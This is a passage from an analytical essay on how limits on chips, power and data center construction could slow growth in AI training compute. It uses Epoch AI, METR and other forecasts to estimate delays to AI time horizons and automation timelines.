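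Construction has also been quicker than the table allows for. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build, and xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. But Epoch AI measures these build times from when land clearing becomes visible, and hyperscalers spend about three years on a site before that. Edelman and Ho list other ways around the delay, such as applying for permits before funding is secured, or benchmarks good enough to show investors a model's value before it goes on sale. They still expect a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one.

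### The largest single site

Growth in the record for computing capacity in one data center is the best evidence against the lead-time argument. By Epoch AI's count, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, for 2019 to 2025. Growth may not have sped up, though, because the newer trend rests on about ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, it got rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, a range that includes the earlier rate.

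The next stretch looks slower. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, and Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027:

| Site | Date | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | December 2025 | 470,000 |
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
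| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI describes the last two as a return to trend. Extending its trend line to January 2028 gives about 5.3 million H100e, so Hyperion would still be 30 percent below the trend. These sites are also more likely to open late than early. A pause of over a year followed by a jump is the pattern to expect when lead times are long and companies order ahead.

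Edelman and Ho's argument is also about a lab's total computing capacity. We can't infer that from a single record site, because a company can set a record by putting more of its chips in one place.

### How long, and how large, can a training run be?

A lab can put a larger share of its computing power into one model, so its largest training run can grow faster than its chip supply for a while. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Part of that growth came from longer runs, which needed no extra chips. In Epoch AI's data on 38 models, training time has risen 1.4-fold a year and accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018.

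Longer runs stop paying off eventually, because a run locks in the algorithms and chips available when it began. A lab that waits can start with better ones. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. For a given finishing date, the run that produces the most useful computation has a length, in years, of:

**1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71**

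That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. If the trend continues, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold, unless labs add chips faster or spread the run over more sites. A shortage would raise the limit a little. If algorithms improved only twofold a year because labs had less computing for experiments, the best length would be about 12 months.

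Run length also feeds into power. In *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper from Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, the power needed for the largest run grows by:

**growth in computing ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)**

If computing grows 4.5-fold a year while efficiency and run length each grow 1.4-fold, power grows 2.3-fold, close to the historical 2.2-fold. If run length grows only 10 to 20 percent a year, power has to grow about 2.8-fold. The white paper estimates that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. It doesn't model whether anyone could supply that much, and it says the upper end may not be feasible.

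OpenAI's 30 GW would be enough for a 4 GW training run, but a 16 GW run would take more than half of it. The power could come from several campuses, since Google DeepMind has already trained models that way. The harder problem is that the run would displace experiments and inference (serving users). The white paper divides today's AI power about equally between training, experiments and inference. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than final training runs did.

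Final training runs therefore use a small enough share of a lab's computing that the lab can raise that share for a time. If they use a tenth, and the lab's total computing only doubles each year, its largest run can still grow fivefold a year for about 21 months before it takes half the total. Edelman and Ho similarly thought labs could keep scaling training for another one to two years after the slowdown began. Doing so leaves less computing for experiments, which slows the search for better algorithms, or for users, which cuts the revenue that pays for the chips. A shortage also makes serving users more profitable, which gives labs a reason to shift computing away from training.

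### From computing power to time horizons

The clearest estimate of how much a shortfall would delay AI capabilities comes from a model built on time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

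OpenAI's computing power for research and training grew at nearly the same rate over those years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to one if the other slowed. Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
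2. Algorithms improve because labs run experiments, and experiments need computing. Each further improvement is harder to find.
3. Both the horizon and computing have grown at steady rates, which is only possible in this model if a given percentage increase in computing always lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage.

It follows that the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing:

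**growth of horizon = e × (1 + a) × growth of computing**

Growth rates here are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that e, the effect of training computing with algorithms held fixed, is 0.454. For a, the effect of experiments on algorithms, they cite 0.95. Multiplying out gives about 0.89, so halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They tested the third step by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for each family and benchmark, and 95 percent after a correction for small training sets. They don't call this decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seem to level off at the top.

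They then fed in OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows around 2028. The delays are measured against the old seven-month trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to computing diminish | 7 years |

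Harder milestones slip further because more of the road to them lies after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction k of its old rate in year s, a milestone due in year t arrives late by:

**(t − s) × (1 ÷ k − 1)**

With growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 comes one year late and one due in 2031 comes three years late.

### What has changed since that forecast

Both inputs to the forecast are out of date, because OpenAI now expects to spend more and progress on the tasks has been faster. METR (2026) revised its task set in January, and by November it described time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

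OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month of work. The horizon would reach a month in autumn 2029 if it doubles every seven months, but in August 2027 if it doubles every four. The earlier date falls before the forecast slowdown begins, so the four-year delay disappears.

The faster pace also conflicts with the model. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in both 2024 and 2025, so under the model the horizon should have doubled about every seven months. If it doubled every four months, something other than total computing power contributed. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from automatically checked attempts, is a likely candidate, since it drove much of the gain in coding and mathematics. Labs could raise spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't do so indefinitely.

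If the proportional rule holds from here, OpenAI's own targets already imply a slowdown. The table starts with OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts, adds 40 percent a year for more efficient chips, and assumes research keeps the same share of the total.

| Period | Growth in computing power per year | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (1.9 to 5.5 GW) | 4.1× | 7 months |
| 2027 (5.5 to 12 GW) | 3.1× | 8 months |
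| 2028–2030 (12 to 30 GW) | 1.9× a year | 15 months |
| 2028–2030, if OpenAI gets only 20 GW | 1.7× a year | 19 months |

Missing the 2030 target by a third would put OpenAI about ten months behind its own plan. The slowdown in growth between 2027 and 2028 is a larger change, and it happens even if every gigawatt arrives on time. Part of that slowdown may not be real, since companies have announced less for later years and OpenAI could still raise its goal. But limits on power and money leave little room for a much higher goal.

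### Algorithms, old chips and AI researchers

**Algorithms.** Labs get more out of each chip every year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 3.5 each year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37. If progress continued at that rate with no growth in chips, effective compute would still rise 3.5-fold a year, compared with about 14-fold when training compute also quadruples.

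Researchers disagree about whether algorithmic progress would continue during a shortfall. In the Whitfill model it can't, because fewer experiments mean fewer discoveries. Kwa and colleagues expected labs to make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was more pessimistic, arguing in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that most important software advances work only at large scale, so labs that stopped scaling might not find them or be able to use them.

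The total computing power of AI chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. At the end of 2025, chips sold that year made up about 65 percent of the total ever sold. If spending froze at a point like that and chips became 30 percent more cost-effective a year, the total would grow 85 percent in the first year, 60 percent in the second, 49 percent in the third and 42 percent in the fourth. Retiring old chips would lower these figures somewhat. Growth of 50 percent a year would double the time horizon about every 23 months under the Whitfill rule, which is slow by recent standards but far from a halt.

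If AI agents can do the work of researchers, the supply of research labor could grow much faster than any lab can hire. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model leaves this out, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. An appendix adds research labor as a second input. Based on its numbers, if OpenAI's computing growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the horizon growing as before. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year.

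Sevenfold growth is no longer absurd, because OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has risen so fast. In a heavily redacted November 2026 study, METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But spending on agents is a poor measure of useful research, and the agents run on the same scarce chips as the experiments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also tested models on tasks that need judgment. They asked models to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so for now the speedup probably comes mostly from writing code and running experiments, and a lab's compute limits how many experiments it can run.

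Erdil goes further, objecting that the appendix's formula lets extra labor replace missing computing without limit. Erdil expects that increasing thinking by many orders of magnitude would soon stop helping if experiments and data did not also increase. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for a few months while the stock of computing no more than doubled.

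**Faster economic growth.** The remaining way out is to raise the supply limits. If AI automated much of the economy, output would grow faster, and some of it would go into chip factories and power plants. Erdil finds this more plausible than a software-only singularity. Edelman and Ho similarly suggest that robots could shorten construction. But AI would have to automate a good deal of work with the chips available before the limits rise, and a new chip factory would still take years to start up.

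### Short and long timelines

Forecasters who disagree by decades about when AI will transform work mostly accept that computing growth will slow. They disagree about whether the important milestones will come before or after the slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly again.

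If those early dates are right, a shortage in 2029 or 2030 would come too late to matter much. It would matter more if the dates are too early. In the group's model, computing and human labor grow more slowly in later years, which AI Futures Project explains stretches the late end of the forecast. If automated coding doesn't arrive in the next few years, each further step toward it takes longer.

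METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts the automation of 99 percent of AI research and development around 2032. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly growth in effective compute leads to more automated tasks. METR also calculates that, if computing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, AI would do over 99 percent of that work by 2035 even without full automation. A shortfall would interrupt those rates of improvement, because the supply ceilings are tightest in the years before 2032.

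Erdil used the supply of computing to argue for much longer timelines. In April 2025 Erdil's median estimate was that AI able to do all remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30 percent chance that it would arrive within 10. One reason was that AI would at first need about as much computing as the people it replaced. Erdil put a human brain at 10^15 operations a second, roughly one H100 at 16-bit precision. By that measure, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 equal 20 million people. Even if every lithography machine in the world made AI chips in 2030, they would produce about 440 million H100e that year, equivalent to only 5 percent of the world's population.

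The estimate of the brain could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction, and later events have weakened some of Erdil's other evidence. Erdil noted that AI revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT's release and saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI automated the economy. Anthropic's annualized revenue then grew fivefold in about five months, far faster than its computing power could have. Erdil's median date for full automation had moved to 2040 by November 2026, as reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel. That is still a decade after limits on chips and power start to constrain scaling, which leaves time to raise those limits with new factories, turbines and transmission lines.
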